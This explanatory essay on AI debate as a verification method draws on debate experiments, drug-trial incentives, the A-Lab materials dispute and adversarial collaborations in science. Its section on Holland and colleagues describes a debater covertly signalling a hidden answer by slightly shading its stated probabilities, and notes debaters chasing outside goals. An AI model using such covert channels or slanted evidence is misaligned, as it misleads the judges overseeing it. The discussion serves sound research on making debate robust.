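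The prosecutor's case shows why this ability matters. Suppose a defence lawyer could order a further test on the 60 implicated defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. She could choose one that proves a single defendant guilty but does not separate the guilty from the innocent among the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 (49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits them all, and convictions fall from 60 to one. The prosecutor would then order another test on the 59. As long as the judge is unsure about a defendant, whichever side is losing can gain from another test, so the contest ends only when the judge knows who is guilty.

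This assumes that further tests are free and that some test can separate the remaining cases. If the next experiment costs more than the verdict is worth to the losing side, the judge stays at 49%. The guarantee is also only relative to collusion. If neither side wants the judge to discover something, such as a simulator bug that both solar designs depend on, competition may not reveal it.

Competition is weaker when each side tests only its own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who each reveal information about the quality of their own offering. They reveal more as the number of rivals grows, but everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. If Alice and Bob each brought a training method to a debate and tested only their own, the judge should expect both to withhold some information. Letting each of them test the other's method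 would be better.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivals help. In a laboratory study also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender did. However, the senders were choosing among tests in an abstract game, where nobody had to work out what a good test would be.

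### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the first experiment on AI debate, in 2018, the debaters chose which evidence the judge saw. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel until they had revealed four or six in total. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that made the digit look like a different one.

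| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, liar free to change its claim | After debate, liar committed to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. In the other version, the liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was shown, which made honest debate much easier. If the digit is a 7 and the liar has claimed a 1, the honest debater only needs to show the bar at the top. Without a commitment, it has to rule out eight other digits as well, with the same three pixels. Speaking order also mattered more without a commitment. With six pixels, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when it went first and 81.5% when it went second, because the second player could respond to the other's last move.

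The 88.9% isn't directly comparable with the 59.4%, because the judge chose between two named digits for the first figure and among all ten for the second. The researchers partly made up for this by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if any lie worked. The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is a closer comparison, because the judge chose among all ten digits both times.

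The same rule would help in a debate about an experiment. Suppose Alice says that a training method reduced cheating, and Bob says that something else explains the drop. If Bob can first blame easier tasks, then a faulty counting script, then chance, Alice needs an experiment for each. If he has to name his explanation at the start, one well-chosen experiment may be enough.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge in this study on randomly chosen pixels, so its training included none that a debater had chosen to mislead it. It still did better with debaters than with random pixels, as one would expect from Milgrom and Roberts' argument about opposed interests.

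Most of the lies that succeeded involved an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. To show that a 5 wasn't an 8, the honest debater needed to point to an empty place where an 8 would have ink, which the rules didn't allow. Doctors who can read only the positive trials of a drug have a similar problem, because the evidence against the drug is in the trials they can't see.

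The debaters knew what every pixel would show before revealing it, and before each move they could simulate 10,000 continuations of the game, scored by the actual judge. A debater proposing a new laboratory experiment usually has to guess the result, and can't try thousands of alternatives. So the study is better evidence about choosing which results to show than about choosing which experiments to run.

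Irving and colleagues also built a version in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. One pixel is enough because if Alice says that a certain point is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The possibility of a test can therefore settle many claims that nobody tests. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they didn't run a formal study.

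### Accurate evidence chosen for another purpose

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted view of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can say only accurate things and deserve to win, while choosing evidence that both proves the bridge is unsafe and points to neglected maintenance.

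Journal articles about antidepressants had a comparable effect. The FDA approved all 12 of the older drugs, so a doctor who concluded from the articles that they worked was right by the FDA's standard. But the doctor would have overestimated how well they worked, which matters when choosing between one of these drugs and a different treatment.

Holland and colleagues analyse a narrower version of the problem mathematically, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol. Bob can't detect very small errors in the probabilities that Alice states, so she can signal the answer to a hidden question by stating each one slightly too high for one answer or slightly too low for the other. This barely changes her chance of winning. The amount she reveals grows with the number of steps and with the square of the size of the errors.

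This channel is slow. Holland and colleagues' result covers shading of less than 1 in 2,400 for a computation in which errors don't build up (*K* = 1). If we ignore the constants in the proof, Alice would need roughly six million steps to convey most of a yes-or-no answer. Choosing between whole experiments, as in the bridge example, would let her convey much more, but they don't measure how much. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with real debaters.

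A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a series of steps as well as her error at a single step. Random errors tend to cancel out but deliberate shading of her probabilities doesn't, so averaging over 100 steps lets him detect shading about ten times smaller, though the verifier has to do more work to check his challenge. It's hard to see how to extend this to the choice of experiments. Bob can compare each probability Alice gives with its true value, but if she chooses one sound experiment over another, there is no correct choice to compare hers with, and he would have to run the experiment she left out.

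### Making a bad test unprofitable

The remedies so far rely on someone exposing the missing evidence. Another approach is to make an interested party lose money, on average, when it asks for a test of a claim it knows to be false.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of passing the drug anyway. If approval is worth $100 million, the trial brings in $5 million on average and the company loses $5 million by running it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the trial brings in $50 million on average, a profit of $40 million. The company gains from a trial whenever

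$$\text{false-pass rate} \times \text{value of approval} > \text{cost of the trial}.$$

The regulator needs a false-pass rate below 1% to deter the company from seeking the $1 billion prize. At 0.5%, the company would again lose $5 million on average.

When trials of useless drugs are profitable, they can far outnumber trials of effective ones. If 20 useless drugs are tested for every effective one, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate, about 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

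The same inequality determines whether a company profits from repeating a trial until it passes. At a 5% false-pass rate, a useless drug needs 20 trials on average to pass, at a total cost of $200 million. If the company can hide the failures, this is profitable when a pass is worth $1 billion, but not when it is worth $100 million. An AI agent can repeat a regression on existing data for almost nothing, so cost does little to limit that kind of search.

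Bates and colleagues apply the calculation to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the average profit or loss from testing a placebo.

| Requirement for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
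| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA usually requires two successful trials, which deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest rule isn't typical, but the agency did approve the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. It also uses judgment that no such table captures, and estimates of trial costs vary enormously.

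The regulator could let the company earn more when the evidence is stronger, rather than offering all or nothing. Bates and colleagues show that a useless drug is unprofitable under such a scheme exactly when the permitted profit divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value, the measure of evidence that POPPER uses. An e-value of 30 from a $10 million trial would then allow a profit of up to $300 million.

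Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to companies that can stop a trial whenever they like. One of their schemes pays the company each time the evidence for its drug reaches a set level. As with POPPER's running total, the evidence for a useless drug has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a level *a*. So for a $10 million entry cost, the regulator could promise $100 million when the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. If the drug is useless, each promise pays the company at most $5 million on average, so it can't expect a profit no matter when it stops.

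### Costs and prizes in a debate

A debater doesn't pay for the experiment, so the cost won't deter it from demanding one. The developer would have to deduct a stake from its training reward for demanding a test. The prize is the difference between the rewards for winning and losing.

Suppose that difference is 1 point, the side favoured by the test wins, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate. If Alice expects to lose without a test, demanding one is worth 0.05 points to her when she knows her claim is false and 0.80 when she knows it is true. Any stake between these figures deters her from demanding a test only when her claim is false.

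The stake can also be too high. Suppose the human judge would wrongly side with Alice 30% of the time. Bob knows that she is wrong, and a test would raise his chance of winning from 70% to 95%. He gains 0.25 points from demanding the test, so he won't demand it if the stake is 0.30, and some false claims will survive untested. In this example, the stake should be between 0.05 and 0.25. The range shrinks as the judge improves, because the test then adds less to Bob's chance of winning.

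Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows whether its drug works, but a debater often won't know whether its claim is true. If Alice expects to lose without a test and thinks her claim is true with probability *q*, a test gives her a 0.05 + 0.75*q* chance of winning. With a stake of 0.20, she should demand one only if *q* is above 20%. The stake therefore discourages her from testing claims she thinks are unlikely to be true, but it can't stop a confident debater from making an honest mistake. If she accurately estimates that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, a pass raises that probability to 80%, compared with 64% for a claim that started at 10%.

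The prize is harder to control. The calculation assumes that a debater cares only about its reward in this debate. If it also wanted a company to adopt its research plan, or the judge to believe something about the bridge's maintenance, winning could be worth much more than 1 point to it. A stake of 0.20 would then not deter it, just as a $50 million trial doesn't deter the maker of a useless drug that would bring in $100 billion if approved. The developer could demand a stricter test, as the FDA does with its second trial, but would have to guess the size of the prize to decide how strict the test should be.

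## A robotic laboratory and its disputed new materials

A stake or a second trial can discourage a debater from asking for a bad experiment, but someone still has to interpret the result of a good one. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in California made hundreds of powders, and its software reported that they included 41 new compounds. Chemists disagreed about what the powders contained, though nobody seriously disputes that the robots made them. The official correction took more than two years.

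### From a computed crystal to a verdict

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The paper's original version reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In effect, it claimed that each of those compounds was new and that the robots had made it.

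The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. The researchers picked compounds that existed there only as calculations and were predicted to be stable or nearly stable. They dropped any that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from 24,000 papers, and any likely to react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose those with readily available ingredients.

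For each target, one AI model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar known compounds, and another chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the results so far to suggest another recipe.

The X-ray machine records the angles at which X-rays bounce off the powder most strongly. These angles depend on how the atoms are spaced, so each kind of crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, and a mixture produces several overlapping patterns. A neural network identified the compounds that were probably present. A second program then used *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of those crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This gave the share of each compound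 by weight.

Both programs had little data to work from. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the software used patterns calculated from the predicted crystals. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that such predictions overstate a crystal's volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks. A correction reduced the error to just under 2%. The refinement program was trained on eight patterns from a single compound, and the researchers tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, although the A-Lab's targets contained 33 different elements. The program was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns, which it could sometimes do by adjusting the wrong crystal.

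### Atoms in order or at random

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 41 compounds, plus two that the researchers had made with some human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 that they counted as full successes. In 18 cases the calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion, and in three the compound was already in a database of known crystals. The most common error, in 24 compounds, concerned how the atoms were arranged.

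In a crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the metal atoms sit at fixed positions. Magnesium and nickel each have their own positions if the crystal is *ordered*, and are mixed at random over the same positions if it is *disordered*. Disordered crystals are very common, but the Materials Project lists only ordered ones, because its calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. The ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can therefore look like a new material. Leeman and colleagues think about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

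X-ray diffraction can sometimes distinguish ordered from disordered forms. The ordered form of one target, Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, would produce a peak near 21 degrees that the measured pattern doesn't have. The A-Lab researchers had fitted a disordered version and counted it as a success. Leeman and colleagues identify the disordered material as a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years.

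For another target, made of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, the X-ray test was almost useless. Electrons scatter X-rays, and tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number of electrons, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. The ordered target and a known disordered compound therefore have almost identical calculated patterns, so data that fit one well also fit the other.

Only one success, CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>, escaped criticism, and even that turned out to exist in nature. Szymanski and colleagues say that after they submitted their paper, another group described the compound as a new mineral.

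Leeman and colleagues recovered the measurements by tracing the published graphs, which lost some detail, and they don't claim that their fits are the best possible. But their main argument needs only a rival explanation that fits about as well. They say that a chemist who claims a new material should first rule out every known one that could realistically have formed. In a debate, Bob could use this rule without running an experiment by naming a known compound. The verifier would then fit both his compound and Alice's to the existing pattern. If Bob's fits just as well, Alice hasn't shown that she made something new, though she still might have.

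### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better, but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of a robotics project, but it doesn't help a judge who needs to know what the samples contain.

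In January 2026 the journal published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the work. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They confirmed 36 of the other 40 reported successes and found four inconclusive because known compounds could also explain those patterns. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

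The corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered or a partly disordered version. It therefore confirms a weaker claim than the one Leeman and colleagues attacked, and both sides can be mostly right. (The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted as full successes.)

| Claim | Szymanski and colleagues, after the correction | Leeman and colleagues |
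|---|---|---|
| The robots carried out the experiments | Yes | Yes |
| The powder contains the target, ordered or disordered | 36 of 40 confirmed, 4 inconclusive | Fit too poor to rely on in 18 of 36 |
| The atoms are in the predicted order | Not required | No evidence in 24 of 36 |
| The compound is new to science | Not claimed | None of 43 |

The automated test's error rate depends on which of these claims is the leaf claim. For the claim in the second row, the authors' own check left 10% of the software's passes unsupported. For the last claim, every pass may have been false, but settling whether a material is new requires a literature search, not an X-ray pattern.

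Neither side repeated the experiments. Both used the 2023 X-ray data and disagreed about how to interpret it. A verifier should therefore keep the raw measurements and let the debaters challenge the software's analysis of them, which takes far less effort than running another experiment.

Newer software makes this easier. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that searches every plausible combination of compounds and, when several fit, reports them all so that an expert or a further measurement can decide. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, says that the A-Lab group has published a system that flags ambiguous results for human review. In a debate, "undecided" would be a much better answer than a confident guess. Automated reading still isn't solved, though. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant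 machine learning* (2026) describes peaks that the expected compound doesn't explain as a "persistent bottleneck", and notes that testing many candidates by full refinement can take a lot of computation.

### Failures that reflect the recipe

The A-Lab's failures are also weak evidence that a material can't be made. Suppose Alice claims that CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> can be made from common powders, and Bob denies it. The A-Lab first tried four recipes at 1,100 °C and got glassy lumps. At 800 °C, the same four recipes produced other compounds. If the verifier had stopped after these eight experiments, Bob would have won. But the algorithm identified which intermediate compounds were blocking the reaction, and the lab tried two more sets of ingredients. In the thirteenth experiment, at 1,000 °C, one of these sets produced a powder that was 75% CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>.

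The researchers retried 11 failed targets by heating them to a higher temperature or by regrinding and reheating them, and two then formed. In three other cases, the original calculation was probably wrong and the compound may not be stable at all. A failed synthesis can therefore mean that the compound is impossible, that the recipe was bad or that four hours in the furnace wasn't long enough. If Alice claims only that some recipe works, one success can prove her claim, but no number of failures can fully refute it.

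### Seven hours for one result

The A-Lab heats each batch slowly to 300 °C, then faster to its final temperature, and holds it there for four hours. For a recipe at 900 °C, this takes about seven hours, not counting cooling. The X-ray scan takes eight minutes. The 13 experiments on CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> required five rounds of heating, each chosen based on the previous one, so the furnace time alone came to about 35 hours. A program that runs in one second could run about 25,000 times during one round.

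The A-Lab has four furnaces that hold eight samples each, so it can run many experiments at once. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, published when the laboratory opened in 2023, puts its cost at $2 million and its capacity at up to 200 samples a day. It ran 353 experiments in the 17 days, or about 21 a day. Over a year and a half it processed 2,455 samples, fewer than five a day. The $2 million comes to about $800 for each of those samples, excluding wages, powders and electricity, though this figure falls as the laboratory processes more samples.

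At 21 experiments a day, estimating a probability to within 0.1 would take about nine days (185 runs), and estimating it to within 0.01 would take almost two and a half years (18,400 runs). These figures assume that the runs are independent, but eight samples in one furnace share any fault in its temperature, so they may provide much less evidence than eight separate firings.

The laboratory is fast by human standards. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce one or two new materials in five years. Simulation can be slow, since a physics simulation of a single crystal often takes days.

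People still choose the targets, load the powders and containers, clean the sample holders, analyse patterns that the software fits badly, and deal with breakdowns. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of 3.9%, mostly from mechanical problems such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and the affected task stops until someone steps in. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of samples. Without staff on duty at night, a dropped vial could easily delay the test of a disputed claim until morning.

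### Nine successes among 153 people

An experiment can take a lot of work, have no obvious design flaw and still not settle the claim it tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks with or without AI help. Together, the tasks model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team preregistered the trial, kept the investigators unaware of who had AI help and used independent assessors. Earlier hands-on studies had been brief or had involved at most ten people.

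In the group with AI help, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect even a large benefit. The table shows this for three hypothetical effects, assuming two groups of equal size and a test at the standard 5% significance level.

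| Success without AI | Success with AI | Power with 153 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 9% | about 3,300 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 28% | about 640 |
| 50% | 70% | 72% | about 190 |

In the first and last rows, AI help multiplies the success rate by 1.4. When half of people succeed without help, that adds 20 percentage points, which is fairly easy to detect. When only 6.6% succeed without help, it adds fewer than three points, and detecting the increase takes about 17 times as many people. If a judge had thought a 1.4-fold benefit and no benefit equally likely, a test with 9% power that found no significant benefit would lower the chance of a benefit only from 50% to 49%.

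A later statistical model estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI help making beginners a quarter less successful to making them more than two and a half times as successful. If Alice claimed that AI help made a difference and Bob denied it, the judge should call the dispute undecided. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and because AI changes quickly, the results of a slow experiment may be about systems that people have stopped using.

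Alice and Bob could get more information from the same number of people by counting success on individual tasks, which is more common than success on the whole sequence. They would have to agree on this in advance, and it would change the claim. If each of five tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, a beginner would complete all five 3% of the time. If each chance rose to 70%, that figure would rise to 17%. Real tasks are unlikely to be independent, since a careful beginner will tend to do better at all of them. The debaters could therefore agree on the effect per task and still disagree about whether AI help lets more people finish the sequence.

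## Rival theories of consciousness tested by agreed experiments

The two sides in the A-Lab dispute disagreed partly about what "new" meant, which they could have settled before the robots started. In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists who disagree design a test together and write down what each result would mean before they see it. This is probably the closest human counterpart to two debaters submitting to a test. Knowledge at Wharton credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The best-known example, on consciousness, took seven years and ended without a verdict, but one of Kahneman's own, on income and happiness, ended in agreement.

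### What the two sides agreed to

The consciousness study, Cogitate, compared two theories of how brain activity gives rise to experiences such as seeing a face. According to *global neuronal workspace theory* (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is an important part of this network, and a sudden burst of activity called *ignition* starts the broadcast. According to Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. IIT's supporters expect this network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

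Supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments. Mudrik (2025) cites a review which found that a study's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results. In a joint experiment, neither side chooses the methods alone.

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, describe how the two sides reached agreement. In early 2018 a group met to list where the theories' predictions differ. The three researchers leading the project then worked out the experiments with the main theorists, who endorsed the predictions. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project as the first in a series.

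Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results of the main experiment in April 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls, which give precise readings but only from where doctors had placed them.

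Participants watched for particular targets in a series of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Every picture was easy to see, so neither side could blame a failure on faint images. The trials took each person an hour or less, or roughly 230 hours in total. Most of the seven years therefore went to other things, including negotiation, pilot studies, recruitment, analysis and pandemic delays.

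### Which predictions passed

The preregistration contained three predictions for each theory, with criteria for passing and failing.

The first test was about where in the brain a computer program could read what someone was seeing. A theory passed if the program could use activity from the region central to that theory to identify both the picture's category (such as face or object) and the direction it faced. With the electrode data, the program told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also read a face's direction at the back of the brain, but there was no sign of direction in the prefrontal electrode or fMRI data. With prefrontal MEG data, it was right 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and that signal may have leaked from other areas.

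The second prediction was about timing. IIT predicts that activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the picture is shown, while GNWT predicts one burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears. At the back of the brain, activity at 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the picture's duration. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern.

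The third was about which brain areas work in synchrony. IIT's supporters predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, and GNWT's supporters predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that specialise in faces or objects. On the measure agreed in advance, neither appeared. The researchers then tried another measure, which found both kinds of synchrony, but only briefly. This fitted GNWT but not IIT. They labelled this analysis exploratory, so readers know it came after the planned one had failed.

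| Prediction | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the program can read what someone sees | Passed, but not critical to the theory | Passed for category, mostly failed for direction |
| How activity changes over time | Passed, though information about direction didn't last | Failed, with no burst when the picture disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed | Failed on the agreed measure, passed on the exploratory one |

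### How each side read the result

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They invited readers to weigh the evidence and let each camp publish its own interpretation. IIT's supporters accepted that the data didn't support their third prediction, but argued that the study as a whole showed that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*, a reply defending GNWT, stresses that ignition did follow the picture's appearance within the predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds. The preregistered window was narrower, at 300 to 500 milliseconds.

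PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between the camps as "at times, acrimonious", with a low point in 2023. That September, after the first public presentation of the results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to IIT's central ideas, so the press was wrong to say the theory had survived a serious test. IIT's defenders replied that the theory makes testable predictions and that "pseudoscience" describes fields like astrology, not theories one thinks are wrong.

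The letter's narrower complaint has merit, and Ferrante and colleagues largely concede it. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain it operates. The study tested the proposals about location. Melloni and colleagues had called IIT's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction". But GNWT has the same structure as IIT, so that structure alone can't make one theory scientific and the other unscientific.

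### Blaming an assumption

Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. No experiment tests a theory *T* alone. To get a prediction *O* from it, scientists must add auxiliary assumptions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A<sub>n</sub>*:

$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O.$$

If *O* doesn't happen, at least one item on the left is false, but logic alone can't identify which. When the second burst GNWT predicted didn't appear, the error could have been in the idea of a broadcast, or in the assumption that the broadcast needs the prefrontal cortex, that participants consciously noticed the picture disappearing, or that the electrodes were in the right places. IIT's supporters could likewise point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that matter for IIT's third prediction, compared with 472 in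 the prefrontal cortex.

Blaming an assumption can be a legitimate response to a failed prediction. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They blamed the assumption that there was no further planet and soon found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some of them blamed another unseen planet, but this time Newton's theory was at fault.

A judge can still divide the blame sensibly. Suppose a theory and an assumption are independent, and the prediction succeeds if both are true and fails otherwise. After a failure, the probability of the theory is

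$$P(T \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(T)\,[1-P(A)]}{1-P(T)\,P(A)}.$$

If the theory started at 50% and the assumption at 90%, the theory falls to 9%. If the assumption also started at 50%, the theory falls only to 33%. So it helps if both debaters state their confidence in each assumption before the test. If Alice has said she is 90% sure the electrodes are in the right places, she can't expect the judge to blame a failed prediction mostly on their placement.

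Researchers can also test an assumption separately, as they did when they used ten electrodes in visual areas to check whether the method could detect a second burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* accepts that poor sensitivity can't explain GNWT's failure, but still sees the measurements as a bigger problem than the theories, partly because rival theories share some of the predictions. For example, some other theories also place the contents of experience in the prefrontal cortex, so a failed prediction there counts against them too.

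### A narrower claim can still lose

The Duhem–Quine problem makes theories much harder to refute than specific claims. Cogitate did not refute GNWT, but it did refute the claim that, under the agreed analysis, some prefrontal electrodes would show a burst after the picture appeared and another after it disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes showed this pattern, and the claim would still be false if the workspace were in another part of the brain. Because the claim already includes the measurement, little else could explain the failure. Leaf claims in a debate should also include the measurement that will test them.

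Melloni and colleagues wrote that GNWT predicts ignition after the picture's appearance "and possibly also" after its disappearance. Under that wording, the missing second burst would not have refuted the theory. The preregistered criterion, however, required both bursts.

When the tested claim is narrow, a debater can agree to a test whose failure would barely weaken its larger claim. IIT's first prediction, for example, was not critical to the theory, so a failure would have done it little harm. Before the test, the debaters therefore also have to agree on how much a failure would count against the larger claim. Ferrante and colleagues did this roughly, by ranking predictions in advance by how central they were to each theory. They still had no formula for combining the results into a verdict, and say the field urgently needs one.

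Meanwhile, supporters of the rival theories have agreed to more tests. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include supporters of both theories, set out experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### A dispute about happiness that did close

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Kahneman and Deaton used about 450,000 survey responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt worried for much of it. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 working adults on their phones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale.

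*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman settled their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They first agreed that both studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's measure was better. Kahneman accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income, and Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was real, so a good study should be able to find it somewhere. Together they hypothesized that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority.

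They looked for this pattern in Killingsworth's existing data. The earlier study had already set where the plateau should begin, about $100,000 after inflation, so they couldn't pick the income that gave the best result. Among the least happy 15% of people at each income level, happiness rose quickly up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. The change in slope had a p-value of 0.0002. Near the top of the happiness range, the rise became steeper above $100,000, which nobody had predicted. That result is weaker, because its p-value was 0.023 and a simple correction for comparing slopes at five points in the happiness range would raise it to about 0.12.

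The collaborators also explained why each original study had gone wrong. Most people in the 2010 survey gave the happiest possible answers, so its questions could separate unhappy people from the rest but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the plateau. The disputed effect was small, with median happiness differing by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

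This dispute was easier to settle than the one about consciousness because the claim was about a statistical pattern, with no deeper theory to defend, and the data already existed. The collaborators admit they were also lucky, since results from two different studies rarely match so closely. Even so, the analysis went through many versions, and Deaton took no part, so he isn't committed to the agreement.

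A zero-sum debate might have missed that both original studies were partly right. Killingsworth wins if the leaf claim is "average happiness stops rising at high incomes", but Kahneman wins if it is "the least happy people stop gaining at high incomes". Two debaters rewarded only for beating each other would fight over which claim to test, and neither would gain by pointing out what both studies got right.

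### Writing the rule

The choice of decision rule affects how often a true theory fails and a false one passes. Suppose a theory makes three predictions, each tested independently with 90% power, the level Melloni and colleagues planned for medium-sized effects. If the theory has to pass all three tests, a true theory fails 27% of the time. If one pass is enough and each test has a 5% false-pass rate, a false theory passes 14% of the time. Cogitate used both kinds of rule. For the first prediction, the program had to decode both category and direction, but for the second, a lasting signal for any one feature of the picture was enough.

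A debater would push for whichever version of the rule suits its claim, so someone neutral should draft it, as the project leaders did in Cogitate. The debaters should then have a chance to object, because they know best which assumptions are weak.

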